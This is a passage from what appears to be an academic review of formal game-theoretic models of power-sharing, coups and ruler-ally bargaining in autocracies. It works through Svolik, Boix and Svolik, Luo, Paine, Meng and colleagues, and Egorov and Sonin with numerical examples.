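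A more direct test would compare rulers who have succeeded in a power grab with rulers who have not. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Qi 2024) comes fairly close. It compares leaders who took office in a coup with leaders who extended their own power through an "autocoup", using Cox models, which estimate how the rate of losing office differs between groups. The autocoup leaders last longer. Svolik's model predicts this, since an autocoup is a power grab that the allies failed to stop. But a leader may attempt an autocoup only because he is already secure, and leaders who arrive by coup have just shown those around them that coups can work. The comparison therefore can't establish how much of the difference comes from the power grab itself.

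### Power grabs in plain sight

Secrecy may explain less than Svolik argues. When a ruler dismisses the interior minister or arrests a general, everyone at the top of the regime usually knows within hours. The ruler's motive may still be unclear, so Svolik could still be partly right, but rulers have also purged rivals obviously just for being influential, and the remaining allies have let it happen.

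One reason may be that each ally would rather have somebody else take the risk. A coup that stops the ruler benefits every ally, but only those who joined it face execution if it fails. An ally in a coalition of forty can hope that the others will act without him, whereas in a coalition of three he can see that they won't. A large coalition may therefore restrain its ruler less well than a small one, even if it has more troops.

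Allies are also uncertain about each other. *Institutions as Signals* points out that officers may unknowingly join a coup that has no chance of succeeding. A ruler can try to deter them by changing what they believe about his strength. When a prominent person accepts a public post, such as a seat in parliament, he signals loyalty to the ruler, and those considering a plot may then expect less support for it. A weak ruler can also use such posts to bring new people into the coalition, which reduces the plotters' share of it.

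Even allies who can see everything and act together may leave a ruler alone because they fear what they would do to each other afterwards. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. In the model, each member of a regime has a fixed amount of power. Any group can eliminate the rest if it has more total power, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. The survivors can't promise to spare each other in the next round.

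In this model, two people can share power only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one would eliminate the weaker. Three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can share power because no one of them outweighs the other two, and none wants to end up in a pair as the weaker partner. If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins them, the other three eliminate him even though he is the strongest, because they have 12 between them and know that they can share power without him.

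Adding a fifth member with a power of 20 saves the man with 10. The four weaker members have a combined power of 22, enough to eliminate the strongest, but the man with 10 refuses to take part because the others would eliminate him next. Without him, the other three have only 12, so all five members survive. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that the man with 10 corresponds to Lavrentii Beria, whom his colleagues eliminated after Stalin's death. Gehlbach and colleagues add that one can think of the man with 20 as Stalin.

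### When the ruler can choose how strong to become

In the model by Acemoglu and co-authors, the membership of the ruling coalition can change, but each person's strength is fixed. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023), a paper on the programme of the American Economic Association's 2024 meeting, studies a ruler who can openly make himself stronger. Luo objects that in some earlier models, including Paine's, a ruler chooses his level of power at the start of his reign and it stays fixed from then on. In practice, a ruler who has accepted limits may later get a chance to remove them, and a theory of power-sharing should explain why he would not take it.

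The two players in Luo's model are a ruler and an opposition, meaning the people he has to share the spoils with. The ruler's power, *p*, is his chance of winning a fight between them. In some years the opposition is able to fight, and he must either pay it enough to keep the peace or face a fight that eliminates the loser and costs the winner *k*. These years are less frequent when he is stronger. In the other years he pays nothing, and he can sometimes raise *p* to any level up to a physical limit set by military technology, geography and logistics.

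An opposition that expects the ruler to become stronger has a reason to fight while it still can, so he has to pay more to keep the peace. The price is

*S*(*p*) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × [*V*(*p*) − *V*(*q*)]

where *S*(*p*) is what he would pay if his power stayed at *p*. The rest is a premium for the growth that the opposition expects. *V* is the average yearly payoff the opposition can expect at a given level of the ruler's power, *q* is the level he is aiming for, λ measures how soon he is likely to get there, and δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If the price exceeds 1, which is everything the country produces in a year, he cannot pay it and they fight.

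In this worked example, δ is 0.9 and the winner of a fight loses three years' spoils. The opposition can fight in any year with probability (1 − *p*)². When it can't, the ruler has a one in ten chance that year of getting an opportunity to grab power. He now has a 35 per cent chance of winning a fight, and the physical limit on that chance is 60 per cent.

| What the opposition expects the ruler to do | Price of peace, as a share of one year's spoils |
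|---|---|
| Stay at 35% | 0.95 |
| Stop at 40% | 0.99 |
| Go to 60% | 1.14 |

The ruler can give the opposition enough to keep the peace if it believes he will stop at 40 per cent, but not if it expects him to go all the way. At 60 per cent, even a whole year's spoils would not satisfy the opposition, and it would fight him at its next chance. Allowing for that fight, he would average 0.62 a year by going to 60 per cent and 0.64 by stopping at 40, so he has a reason to stop. The limit on his power is therefore self-enforcing, although no council or constitution imposes it.

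With these numbers, any stopping point between about 37 and 41 per cent would work equally well as a limit. Luo uses this to explain why otherwise similar dictatorships concentrate power to different degrees. Having many possible limits also makes the arrangement fragile. If the opposition suspects that the ruler will take everything he can, it will fight at the first opportunity. A ruler who expects the opposition to fight whatever he does has no reason to hold back, so he takes everything he can, as the opposition suspected.

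If the physical limit were 70 per cent, the ruler would prefer to take all the power he could and accept a fight. At 90 per cent, he would be so strong after a power grab that he could keep the peace with small concessions, much like Svolik's established autocrat. But the opposition can foresee this, and to keep the peace beforehand he would have to concede about 1.29. The opposition can fight in 42 per cent of years, while the ruler gets a chance to grab power in only about 6 per cent, so he would reach safety without a fight roughly 12 per cent of the time.

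In Luo's model, everyone can see what the ruler is doing, so he gains nothing by taking power in stages. He makes at most one power grab, which takes him straight to the level of power he wants. The slow accumulation in Svolik's account therefore depends on something Luo leaves out, such as allies who are unsure what they have seen. Luo does show that a ruler can escape his allies without deceiving them, if he gets his chance when they are unable to fight.

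The model also implies, less intuitively, that raising the physical limit on a ruler's power, or giving him more frequent opportunities to grab power, can make it easier to hold him to a low level. The opposition then has more to fear from a first breach, so its threat to fight over one is more believable.

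## Boix and Svolik on when institutions hold

In Svolik's 2009 model, a ruler escapes his allies' control partly because they cannot tell whether he is cheating them. A council or ruling party might help them find out. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that such bodies make a ruler's promises more credible and keep him in office longer, because they let his allies monitor him. But monitoring is useful only while the allies could overthrow him if they caught him cheating. Their model represents the ruler's strength as a number, so one can calculate how strong he must become before a council stops working.

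### What the allies cannot see

The ruler starts with a share *L* of the country's power, such as troops and money he controls himself. To take office he needs a larger share, *K*, so he recruits allies who together hold *K* − *L*. In an earlier version of the paper, Boix and Svolik (2009) describe these allies as notables who have real influence in their own districts but very little nationally. No ally acting alone can hurt the ruler.

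The ruler promises the allies a share of the benefits of governing, such as tax revenue, appointments or policies they want, in return for their support. There are benefits to share except in a crisis, and only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis.

He can therefore cheat either by refusing to pay or by falsely claiming a crisis and keeping the money. An ally can't tell a false crisis from a real one, because no money arrives in either case.

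The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling in favour of a challenger. If they accepted a crisis as an excuse for not paying them, he would claim one every year, so they have to threaten rebellion whenever the money fails to arrive. That threat discourages lying, but it also means an honest ruler faces a rebellion whenever there is a real crisis.

### When a rebellion succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler holds 0.6 of the country's power and needed 0.8 to take office, so his allies hold the 0.2 he lacked. He has just failed to pay them. An ally who joins a successful rebellion gets 1 from the challenger, and one who joins a failed rebellion loses 1. One who stays loyal gets nothing, because the ruler isn't paying. An ally should therefore join if he thinks the rebellion is more likely than not to succeed.

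The support a ruler needs to survive can change after he takes office, for instance because a border war ties down his troops. Suppose he now needs 0.7, so he will fall if more than half of his allies desert him. If everyone knew the figure was 0.7, each ally would do whatever he expected the others to do, as in Myerson's court. The rebellion could then succeed or fail, as it could with any requirement between 0.6 and 0.8. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts.

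In the model, however, each ally has only his own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much support the ruler needs. An ally whose estimate is well above 0.8 joins the rebellion because he thinks the ruler will fall even if everyone else stays loyal. An ally whose estimate is just below 0.8 knows that many of the others probably have estimates above 0.8, so he joins too, and the same reasoning extends to allies with slightly lower estimates. Similarly, an ally whose estimate is well below 0.6 stays loyal because he thinks the ruler could survive without any of them, and this leads allies with slightly higher estimates to stay loyal too.

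The two chains of reasoning meet at 0.7. An ally whose estimate is exactly 0.7 can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than his own, so he regards every turnout from none to all as equally likely. He gives the rebellion an even chance of success and is indifferent between joining and staying at home. The rebellion succeeds above 0.7 and fails below it.

Economists call this kind of model a global game. It replaces the many possible outcomes of a stag hunt with a single outcome that depends on the ruler's strength. If the support he needs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it will exceed the dividing line of 0.7 in 30 per cent of years, so a rebellion has a 30 per cent chance of success. For a ruler who holds 0.2 himself, the dividing line is 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, and rebellions succeed half the time. For one who holds 0.75, the chance is 22.5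 per cent.

A larger loss from failure also makes allies more reluctant to rebel. If an ally lost 3 instead of 1 in a failed rebellion, he would want a 75 per cent chance of success before joining, and a rebellion's overall chance of success against the ruler with 0.6 would drop from 30 to 25 per cent. In the 2009 version, Boix and Svolik made the allies uncertain about what the challenger would give them, instead of about how much support the ruler needed. They found a similar pattern, in which generous pay and harsh punishment both make a rebellion less likely to succeed. A ruler can use one in place of the other, and his choice may depend on which is cheaper for his kind of regime.

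### What a council changes

Suppose the allies now sit on a council that regularly reviews revenue and spending. They can see for themselves whether the treasury is empty. If it is, they have no reason to rebel, so an honest ruler can survive a crisis without a fight.

Formal rules also make some kinds of cheating easier to spot. If the council is supposed to review the budget every spring and the ruler cancels the meeting, the allies know he has broken the agreement even though they haven't seen the budget. The council can't punish him itself, so the allies still have to threaten a rebellion, but they can now reserve it for real breaches.

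Rules without such a threat behind them do little. Svolik (2012), in *When and Why Institutions Contribute to Authoritarian Stability*, quotes a Chinese Communist Party resolution on the party's failure to prevent arbitrary personal rule. The party wrote that it had drawn up laws for inner-party democracy, "but they lacked due authority".

Other researchers, including Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, have explained these institutions as a way to win over opponents of the regime. Boix and Svolik think their more basic function is to make the bargain between a ruler and his supporters hold, whether those supporters are old or newly recruited. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, institutions in several other models also reduce the ruler's information advantage over his allies. In one, by Gehlbach and Philip Keefer, a party helps its members learn whether the ruler has seized other members'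 property. Unlike Myerson's court, Boix and Svolik's council has to establish how much there was to share.

The ruler benefits from this too, because he keeps his office more reliably. Let *b* be the fraction of benefits he has promised, *q* the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *g* the chance of a good year, and δ again the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. *V* is what his office will be worth to him from next year on. In a good year the benefits are 1. If he pays his allies, he has 1 − *b* now and the office afterwards. If he cheats, he has the whole 1 and the office, but only if he survives the rebellion. He therefore pays if

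*q*(1 + δ*V*) ≥ *b*

which means that he would expect to lose at least as much in a rebellion as he would save by cheating.

Institutions affect this calculation by raising *V*. Without them, an honest ruler loses his office in a fraction (1 − *g*)*q* of years, because his allies rebel in every crisis and some of those rebellions succeed. With them, he doesn't lose it at all in the model. Working out *V* in each case gives the least patience a ruler needs if he is to keep his promises:

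Without institutions: δ ≥ (*b* − *q*) / [(*b* − *q*)(1 − (1 − *g*)*q*) + *gq*(1 − *b*)]

With institutions: δ ≥ (*b* − *q*) / [(*b* − *q*) + *gq*(1 − *b*)]

The two conditions differ only in the factor 1 − (1 − *g*)*q*, which is the chance that an honest ruler gets through a year without losing office to a needless rebellion. It is below 1, so it shrinks the denominator and raises the patience required. When *q* is at least as large as *b*, the ruler pays no matter how impatient he is.

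Boix and Svolik assume in their model that a council reveals everything about the year's benefits. This is a strong assumption, since rulers can falsify accounts. Boix and Svolik say the argument works similarly if the information is imperfect but still useful.

### How strong is too strong

We can see what the conditions imply by keeping the invented numbers from the rebellion example and assuming the ruler has promised his allies half of the benefits. Good times come half the time, and δ is 0.77.

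If the ruler holds 0.6 of the country's power, ruling honestly is worth 0.72 to him without a council and 1.09 with one. Cheating saves him 0.5. Without a council, he expects to lose only 0.47 in the resulting rebellion, so he cheats. With a council, he expects to lose about 0.55 because his position is worth more, so he doesn't cheat.

| Ruler's own share of power (*L*) | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Patience needed without institutions | Patience needed with institutions | Outcome when δ is 0.77 |
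|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | None | None | Sharing works either way |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.73 | Sharing works only with institutions |
| 0.75 | 22.5% | 0.92 | 0.83 | Sharing fails even with institutions |
| 0.8 or more | No allies to rebel | – | – | The ruler needs nobody |

The ruler in the first row is so easy to remove that cheating to save half would give him an even chance of losing everything. He would pay even if he didn't care about the future. At the other extreme, a ruler who holds 0.8 can take office alone and doesn't need to promise anything.

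With these numbers, sharing without institutions works until the ruler holds about 0.55 of the country's power. A council raises that limit to about 0.66, a fairly modest gain that depends on how well the council can tell real crises from false ones. If it never confirmed a false crisis but could confirm only half of the real ones, the ruler with 0.6 of the power would need a patience of almost exactly 0.77, so the bargain would barely hold.

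A ruler who holds between 0.66 and 0.8 still needs allies, but he is too hard to remove for them to trust him to split the benefits equally. He cheats them every year, and they stay with him only until a rebellion looks likely to succeed. At 0.75, this happens in 22.5 per cent of years, so he can expect to last a little over four years. In the model, a weaker ruler who holds 0.6 and has a council never faces a rebellion. Moving from 0.6 to 0.75 therefore makes a ruler less safe, and he has to reach 0.8 to be safe again. Boix and Svolik predict frequent changes of leader in regimes where sharing has broken down.

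This makes a growing *L* dangerous for the ruler as well as for his allies. It could grow because he acquires a private guard or oil revenue that nobody else controls, or in principle because AI systems take over work that his allies' men used to do. If *L* stops growing when he can almost govern alone, he may lose the benefits of sharing power without gaining the security of a ruler who needs nobody.

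The ruler can't make his promises more credible by recruiting more allies. Suppose the ruler with 0.75 brings in enough people to raise his coalition from 0.8 to 0.9 of the country's power. More of them would now have to desert before he fell, so the chance that a rebellion succeeds drops from 22.5 to 17.5 per cent. He has even less to fear from cheating them, so they have even less reason to believe him.

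Harsher punishment has the same drawback as extra allies. If the ruler with 0.6 raises the penalty for a failed rebellion from 1 to 3, the chance of success falls to 25 per cent. He then expects to lose only about 0.46 by cheating, and the bargain fails even with a council. A ruler who wants people to believe his promises may therefore have to punish plotters lightly, at least before he has cheated anyone. Hard times can also break the bargain, because the ruler has less reason to protect an office that brings in less. If good years came only three times in ten, the same ruler would cheat with or without a council.

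Gehlbach and colleagues find a similar pattern in a simplified version of Myerson's model with only two allies. The ruler survives if both help him and falls if neither does. If only one helps, his chance of survival depends on his own strength. Suppose that helping costs an ally 3 each time, and that the regime's survival is worth 4 to each ally and 5 to the ruler. Each ally then needs a wage of 2 to help in both of two crises. If the ruler would have a 50 per cent chance with one ally, he pays both even when neither can see what the other gets, because losing one is too dangerous. At 70 per cent, he would rather cheat one of them, unless an institution lets them find out what each was paid. At 75 per cent or more, each ally would help in the second crisis even if the other had deserted, so they can no longer deter cheating by threatening to desert together.

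In both models, therefore, institutions make the most difference to rulers of moderate strength. Very weak rulers have to keep their promises anyway, and very strong ones can ignore their allies' complaints.

### Could they agree on a smaller share?

The collapse at 0.75 depends on what the ruler has promised. His allies hold only 0.05 of the country's power at that point, so it seems odd that they still insist on half of the benefits. With a council, he could credibly offer them about 44 per cent. That would be better for them than nothing, and better for him because they would stop trying to overthrow him. Boix and Svolik allow for this in the 2009 version, where they say sharing may become impossible without renegotiating the allies' share.

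If the promised share always fell in proportion to the allies' power, the example would have no unstable range. At 0.75, the ruler would owe his allies only about 6 per cent, so little that he would pay it however impatient he was. Boix and Svolik acknowledge in a footnote that a ruler's own strength makes a rebellion less likely to succeed, but also means he has fewer allies to pay and less to gain by cheating them.

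The prediction of instability is therefore most convincing where the allies can't or won't accept less. They might refuse because they have followers to pay, or because they worry that the ruler would use the savings to become stronger and then demand another cut, much as Svolik's ruler moves from one power grab to the next. The model leaves out this second reason because it keeps the ruler's power the same from year to year.

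Nobody can observe *L* directly. If researchers inferred that a ruler had become too strong for his council just because he stopped convening it, the theory could never be proved wrong. Boix and Svolik's cross-national tests therefore use outside indicators, such as a country's dependence on a few exports, which tends to put more money in the ruler's hands.

### Do beliefs or strength decide?

In Myerson's account, a ruler falls because his captains stop expecting each other to support him. Boix and Svolik object that such beliefs can't be independent of who is stronger. Courtiers may all believe that a ruler who cheats will fall, but if his guards outnumber everyone they can muster, they will be wrong, and they probably know it. Boix and Svolik are blunter in the 2009 version, where they accept that shared norms could in principle coordinate a rebellion but doubt that norms usually decide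 the outcome when so much is at stake. They think that facts such as the distribution of power matter more.

Boix and Svolik are right about an important gap in Myerson's model. Myerson's ruler has no military strength apart from his captains, so in Boix and Svolik's terms the ruler's *L* is zero. This makes it fairly natural for Myerson to assume that an angry court can remove the ruler. But it also means the model can't cover the case that matters most here, in which a ruler builds up forces of his own until the court can no longer remove him.

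But Myerson doesn't treat beliefs as independent of strength either. In his model, nobody joins a leader who is expected to have too few followers. He describes a leader's supporters as confident both of the leader's reliability and "of their own collective strength". A defender of Myerson could also point to the two-ally version above, in which the ruler has some strength of his own and the allies' shared expectations still restrain him, up to a limit. So the ruler's own strength can be added to Myerson's argument without giving up the rest of it.

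High stakes can also support the opposite argument. An officer who will face a firing squad if too few others join him has more reason than most people to care what the others will do.

The earlier example of the ruler who holds 0.6 shows how much allies' beliefs about each other matter. In Boix and Svolik's model, a rebellion against him succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If his allies could always count on each other to rebel whenever they were jointly strong enough to win, it would succeed 40 per cent of the time. If they always expected each other not to rebel, it would succeed only when the ruler was bound to fall anyway, which is 20 per cent of the time. He would share the benefits at 40 per cent even if his allies couldn't check the accounts, but at 20 per cent he would cheat them even if they could.

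For the ruler who holds 0.75, the corresponding range is only 20 to 25 per cent, and nowhere in it could his allies make him keep the promise of half the benefits, even if they trusted each other completely. Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right. Beliefs can decide the outcome while a ruler is of middling strength, but they matter less as he approaches the point where he can govern alone.

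David Hume, whom Myerson also draws on, gave beliefs an even larger role. Svolik opens his chapter with a passage in which Hume describes a usurper whose followers may want him gone. Their "ignorance of each other's intentions keeps them in awe", and Hume calls this the only reason the usurper is safe. If that were the only reason, a council where followers could talk to each other would endanger any usurper, however many troops he had.

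Boix and Svolik get a single prediction from their model because each ally's information is private and slightly different. Other assumptions can give other results. Slides from a 2024 game theory course on MIT OpenCourseWare show that in a game of this type, the point at which players switch from one action to the other can lie anywhere, depending on the expectations they start with. Malis and Smith (2022) study a global game in which a foreign government decides whether to give an embattled ruler diplomatic support. They report that this decision, a deliberate signal, is central to whether the model gives a determinate prediction.

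This matters for councils in particular because their members learn things together. If a general openly contradicts the ruler at a meeting and nobody arrests him, everyone present sees it and knows that the others saw it too. The council in Boix and Svolik's model makes the year's benefits public, but each ally's estimate of the ruler's weakness stays private. A real council would probably reveal something about both the benefits and the ruler's weakness. More than one outcome could then be possible again, with the allies' expectations of each other deciding which one occurs, as Myerson supposes.

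Shared expectations also matter in Boix and Svolik's own account of how a rebellion starts. In another footnote in the 2009 version, they write that when no rebellion is under way, an ally has no reason to consider a challenger's offer as long as the others don't. A missed payment can set off a rebellion only because the allies all treat it as the signal for one, and they could just as well have settled on a cancelled meeting or the arrest of a council member. The balance of power affects whether the allies would win, but they still need a common understanding of what they would fight over, which is much the same as Myerson's personal constitution.

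## Later models in which sharing power also endangers the ruler

In the models so far, a court or council restrains the ruler and leaves him safer. But allies who can meet to compare complaints can also meet to plan a coup, even against a ruler who has cheated nobody. Meng and colleagues observe that scholars of authoritarian stability have paid little attention to this danger. Scholars of civil wars and coups have tended to assume the opposite, that a government post makes a rival more dangerous without making the ruler's promises to him much more believable. Meng and colleagues think sharing power usually makes the ruler's promises more believable and his rivals more dangerous, so it can lengthen or shorten his time in office.

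### What enforces a bargain

Meng and colleagues call the enforcement of a deal institutional if the ruler has given up control of some decisions, as the English Crown did after 1688. They call it coercive if his allies can use force against him. After unrest in several Russian provinces, the tsar made an institutional concession in 1864 by creating the zemstvos, local councils that could levy taxes and spend the revenue on local services.

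Meng and colleagues classify Myerson's court as coercive enforcement because it helps the captains act together against the ruler. Boix and Svolik's council seems to belong in the same category for the same reason. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of enforcement is holding a regime together. A ruler who keeps his bargain for thirty years may do so out of fear or because everyone has come to take the rules for granted, and in either case nobody has to use force.

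### Institutions that are too weak or too strong

A ruler with weak institutions can't make himself trustworthy just by promising stronger ones. Meng and colleagues explain why with a 2021 model by their co-author Robert Powell. The ruler offers his opponents a permanent share of the budget, but he can try to sabotage the deal before it takes effect, and he can't commit not to. Suppose an officer could get 6 by rebelling now, and the deal is worth 10 to him if it takes effect and 2 if the ruler sabotages it. He should accept only if he thinks the deal has at least an even chance of taking effect. If sabotage usually works, he refuses, and the ruler can't build the institution that would have made his promises credible.

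After removing Omar al-Bashir in 2019, Sudan's army promised elections within 39 months. In October 2021 the generals dissolved the government they shared with civilians. Meng and colleagues cite the army's promise as one that no institution was strong enough to enforce.

A ruler who creates a strong institution can lose more power than he meant to give up. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, study autocrats who are considering free elections but fear that they would lose all influence. These autocrats can write a constitution that protects their privileges, but the elected government would prefer to replace it, and may keep it only because the old elite could stage a coup. If the old elite loses control of the army after years out of office, it can lose its privileges too, and an elite that foresees this won't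 start the transition.

Fearon and Francois conclude that formal veto rights are not enough, and that transitions from above are cases of power-sharing in which the old elite keeps control in practice. Myanmar's 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army. The army also kept its guns and used them to remove the elected government in February 2021.

In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe a similar fear of a "slippery slope". A ruler might gain by giving the middle class some power, because people work harder and produce more when their property is secure. But the middle class would then have a say in who gets power next, and its choice might cost him his office. He may therefore share nothing, even though he would prefer to share a little.

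### Allies with armies

Where institutions are too weak to enforce a deal, a ruler can let his allies control armed forces. For example, he may appoint an independent defence minister or bring rebel units into the national army. These troops help an ally protect his position, but they also improve his chances of overthrowing the ruler. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect.

In 1979 the three main factions in Chad's civil war agreed to divide the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among themselves and to merge their armies. Before the armies merged, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, attacked the government with his own troops, and in 1982 he won. Paine cites the case as an example of the risk in such deals. The example is imperfect because Habré already had an army when he became defence minister, so the deal can't have created the whole threat,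 but it did give him a senior post while his army was still intact.

The Peshmerga, the Kurdish militia in northern Iraq, made it riskier for Baghdad to break its autonomy agreements with the Kurds, but also made it easier for the Kurds to break away. When wars with the United States weakened Baghdad, after 1991 and again after 2003, the Kurds already had a government and an army with which to become independent in practice, though not formally.

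Scholars disagree about which effect is stronger in postcolonial Africa. Philip Roessler argues that rivals who join a government gain opportunities to stage a coup but little assurance that they will keep their posts, so sharing power leads to conflict. Anne Meng agrees that insiders are better placed to stage a coup, but she thinks some concessions stop the ruler from consolidating his power, which gives insiders future benefits they would not want to risk. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether insiders can trust the ruler to keep sharing power.

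Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that long wars force rebel leaders to delegate to their commanders, and that this shared history makes their later promises credible. A former rebel leader can then give one of those commanders the defence ministry at less risk.

### Three conditions for sharing

Meng and colleagues set out three conditions for a ruler to share power. His allies must be able to punish him if he excludes them. They must be willing to leave him in place if he includes them. And he must prefer the resulting limits on his power and income to what would happen if he did not share power.

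Allies can punish exclusion without weapons. Merchants in medieval Europe could hide their wealth from the king, so many kings granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. Rulers also differ in how much punishment they have to fear. Ahmadou Ahidjo took office in Cameroon without broad support and had to share power to avoid a coup. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who had led the independence movement in Côte d'Ivoire, was strong enough to govern without sharing power.

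The ruler's own side can also resist sharing power. Generals often oppose bringing former rebels into the army, partly because they would lose influence and have to serve beside men who killed their comrades.

### When a ruler would rather fight

Paine's model shows why a ruler might reject a limit on his power even if it would save him from a revolt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 1 a year and that everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The opposition can fight in only one year in twenty, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the country's output. If the ruler shares no power, the opposition has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

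Temporary payments can't prevent fighting here. Even if the ruler handed over the country's entire output every time the opposition could fight, this would be worth an average of only 0.145 a year to the opposition, while fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. He therefore has to offer a permanent share, such as cabinet posts or control of a region. This makes the opposition stronger, so he must give it as much as it could then expect from fighting.

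| Opposition's chance of winning after the deal | What the ruler must give it | What he keeps | What he can expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The ruler shares power if it raises the opposition's chance to 60 per cent, but fights if it would raise it to 70. In general, he shares if

Δ*p* × (1 − *μ*) ≤ *μ*

where Δ*p* is the increase in the opposition's chance of winning and *μ* is the fraction of output that a war destroys. With these numbers, he changes his mind at 65 per cent.

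The war in the second row leaves the opposition with 0.32 and the ruler with 0.48. Both would prefer a deal that gave the opposition 0.4 and the ruler 0.6. But once the opposition could get 0.56 by fighting, it would not settle for 0.4, and the ruler knows this. The opposition now has the commitment problem, because it can't promise not to use its new strength.

The size of the permanent share doesn't affect what the ruler keeps, since whatever he gives away for good reduces what he has to pay in dangerous years. *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing* (Paine 2024) shows more generally that permanent and temporary concessions are perfect substitutes unless reforming institutions somehow harms the ruler. Here, reform harms him by strengthening the opposition.

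A war can also start when both sides would accept the deal in the first row. Suppose the opposition can fight in one year in ten instead of one in twenty. If it expects the ruler to share power the next time it can fight, it does slightly better by taking a year's output now and waiting than by fighting. This tempts the ruler to postpone the deal, and only the risk of a revolt deters him. With these numbers, he offers to share power about nine times out of ten when the opposition can fight, and a war breaks out about 8 per cent of the time.

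Paine also considers a ruler who sometimes gets a chance to cancel the deal in quiet years, when the opposition can't fight. In the earlier example, the opposition can fight in one year in twenty and would win 60 per cent of the time. If the ruler could cancel in more than about 18 per cent of quiet years, that opposition would reject even a promise of everything the country produced.

More troops might help the opposition defend the deal. Suppose they raised its chance of winning to 70 per cent and meant the ruler could cancel the deal in only 10 per cent of quiet years. The opposition could then accept a generous enough offer, but the ruler would rather fight such a strong opponent than make that offer. Giving the opposition more troops can therefore make up for weak institutions only while the ruler is willing to do so.

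A ruler may even exclude people he knows will eventually rebel. Meng and colleagues describe another of Paine's models, in which exclusion keeps rivals weak and postpones the conflict. Suppose sharing power would give a ruler 50 a year with no risk of overthrow, while exclusion would give him 80 a year with a one in twenty risk of overthrow each year. If he again values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, sharing power is worth 500 to him and exclusion about 550. A ruler who wants the largest lifetime income would therefore choose exclusion, whereas many theories assume that rulers put survival first.

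### Armies that won't defend him

Keeping capable officers out of the army protects a ruler from coups but weakens him against rebels and foreign armies. The usual view is that he should accept the higher risk of a coup from a competent army when these enemies are a serious threat. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that soldiers can also betray him by refusing to fight his enemies. A competent army often survives regime change, so its officers may have little reason to risk their lives for him.

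Suppose a weak army that always fights would defeat half of all rebellions. A competent army would defeat 90 per cent if it always fought, but it stays in barracks during half of them, so it defeats only 45 per cent. The ruler is better off with the weak army even if the competent one would never stage a coup. Paine concludes that a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime.

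McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, are more optimistic about outside threats. They point out that officers who overthrow the government must then defeat its enemy themselves, so a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive. Officers who expect the enemy to execute them if it wins have good reason to fight for the ruler, but those who expect to keep their commands can let him fall without staging a coup.

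### Loyal advisers and bad information

Rulers also need advisers to tell them things they can't find out themselves. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, argue that an able adviser is dangerous because he can judge which plotters are worth joining. The threat of punishment provides only limited deterrence, because the ruler must survive the plot to carry it out. Weak rulers therefore tend to appoint mediocre but loyal people.

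In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) build a longer-running model on this idea. They observe that a ruler who relies on someone's private information is in effect sharing power with that person. When a challenger appears, the ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable. He can take a precaution that keeps him safe but reduces his payoff, or do nothing and lose office if he is vulnerable. His adviser gets a signal about the danger that is correct with probability *θ*. The adviser can report it truthfully or say that all is well.

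If the ruler survives, he pays an honest adviser *w* and punishes a liar, who loses *k*. If the challenger wins, he rewards the adviser with *R*, whose size only the adviser knows beforehand. An adviser who sees signs of danger lies if

*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)] × (*w* + *k*)

where *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable. The right-hand side falls as *θ* rises, so better advisers are cheaper to bribe. In this example, *q* is 0.25, *w* is 1, *k* is 4, and the rewards on offer follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4.

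| | Able adviser (*θ* = 0.9) | Mediocre adviser (*θ* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| How sure he is of the danger after seeing signs of it | 75% | 44% |
| Smallest reward for which he will lie | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Chance that the ruler loses office | 14% | 10% |
| Chance that the ruler takes precautions | 15% | 34% |
| Chance that he takes precautions he doesn't need | 4% | 19% |

The mediocre adviser stays loyal because he doesn't trust his own judgment and would suffer if he lied and the ruler turned out to be safe. The able adviser gives the ruler fewer false alarms but is more likely to betray him. A ruler should prefer the mediocre adviser if losing office would be more than about five times as bad for him as taking a precaution.

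Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. Killing a defeated rival reduces the chance of another challenge soon, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing. Anyone who overthrows him will then want him dead, because he could return to power and kill again. Since he could now lose his life as well as his office, he chooses advisers more for loyalty and less for ability. Egorov and Sonin call this combination of repression and poor decisions a "degenerate autocracy".

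Some regimes avoid this pattern because a ruler who spares his rivals can expect them to spare him. Seventeen of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once, so they must have survived leaving it at least once. But if everyone expects winners to kill losers, whether or not those losers spared their own rivals, a ruler gains nothing by sparing his, and the killing continues.

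A ruler can get better advice from a council because its members can pool what they know and because he can risk appointing abler people. The risk is lower because a member considering betrayal has to worry about whether the others will also betray the ruler, and so wants a larger bribe. The council helps the ruler because its members find it hard to act together, whereas in Myerson's model the ruler benefits when his captains can act together.

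The adviser in this model can only help someone else take power. Gehlbach describes a paper in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to take power himself in a coup.

### The invasion of Ukraine

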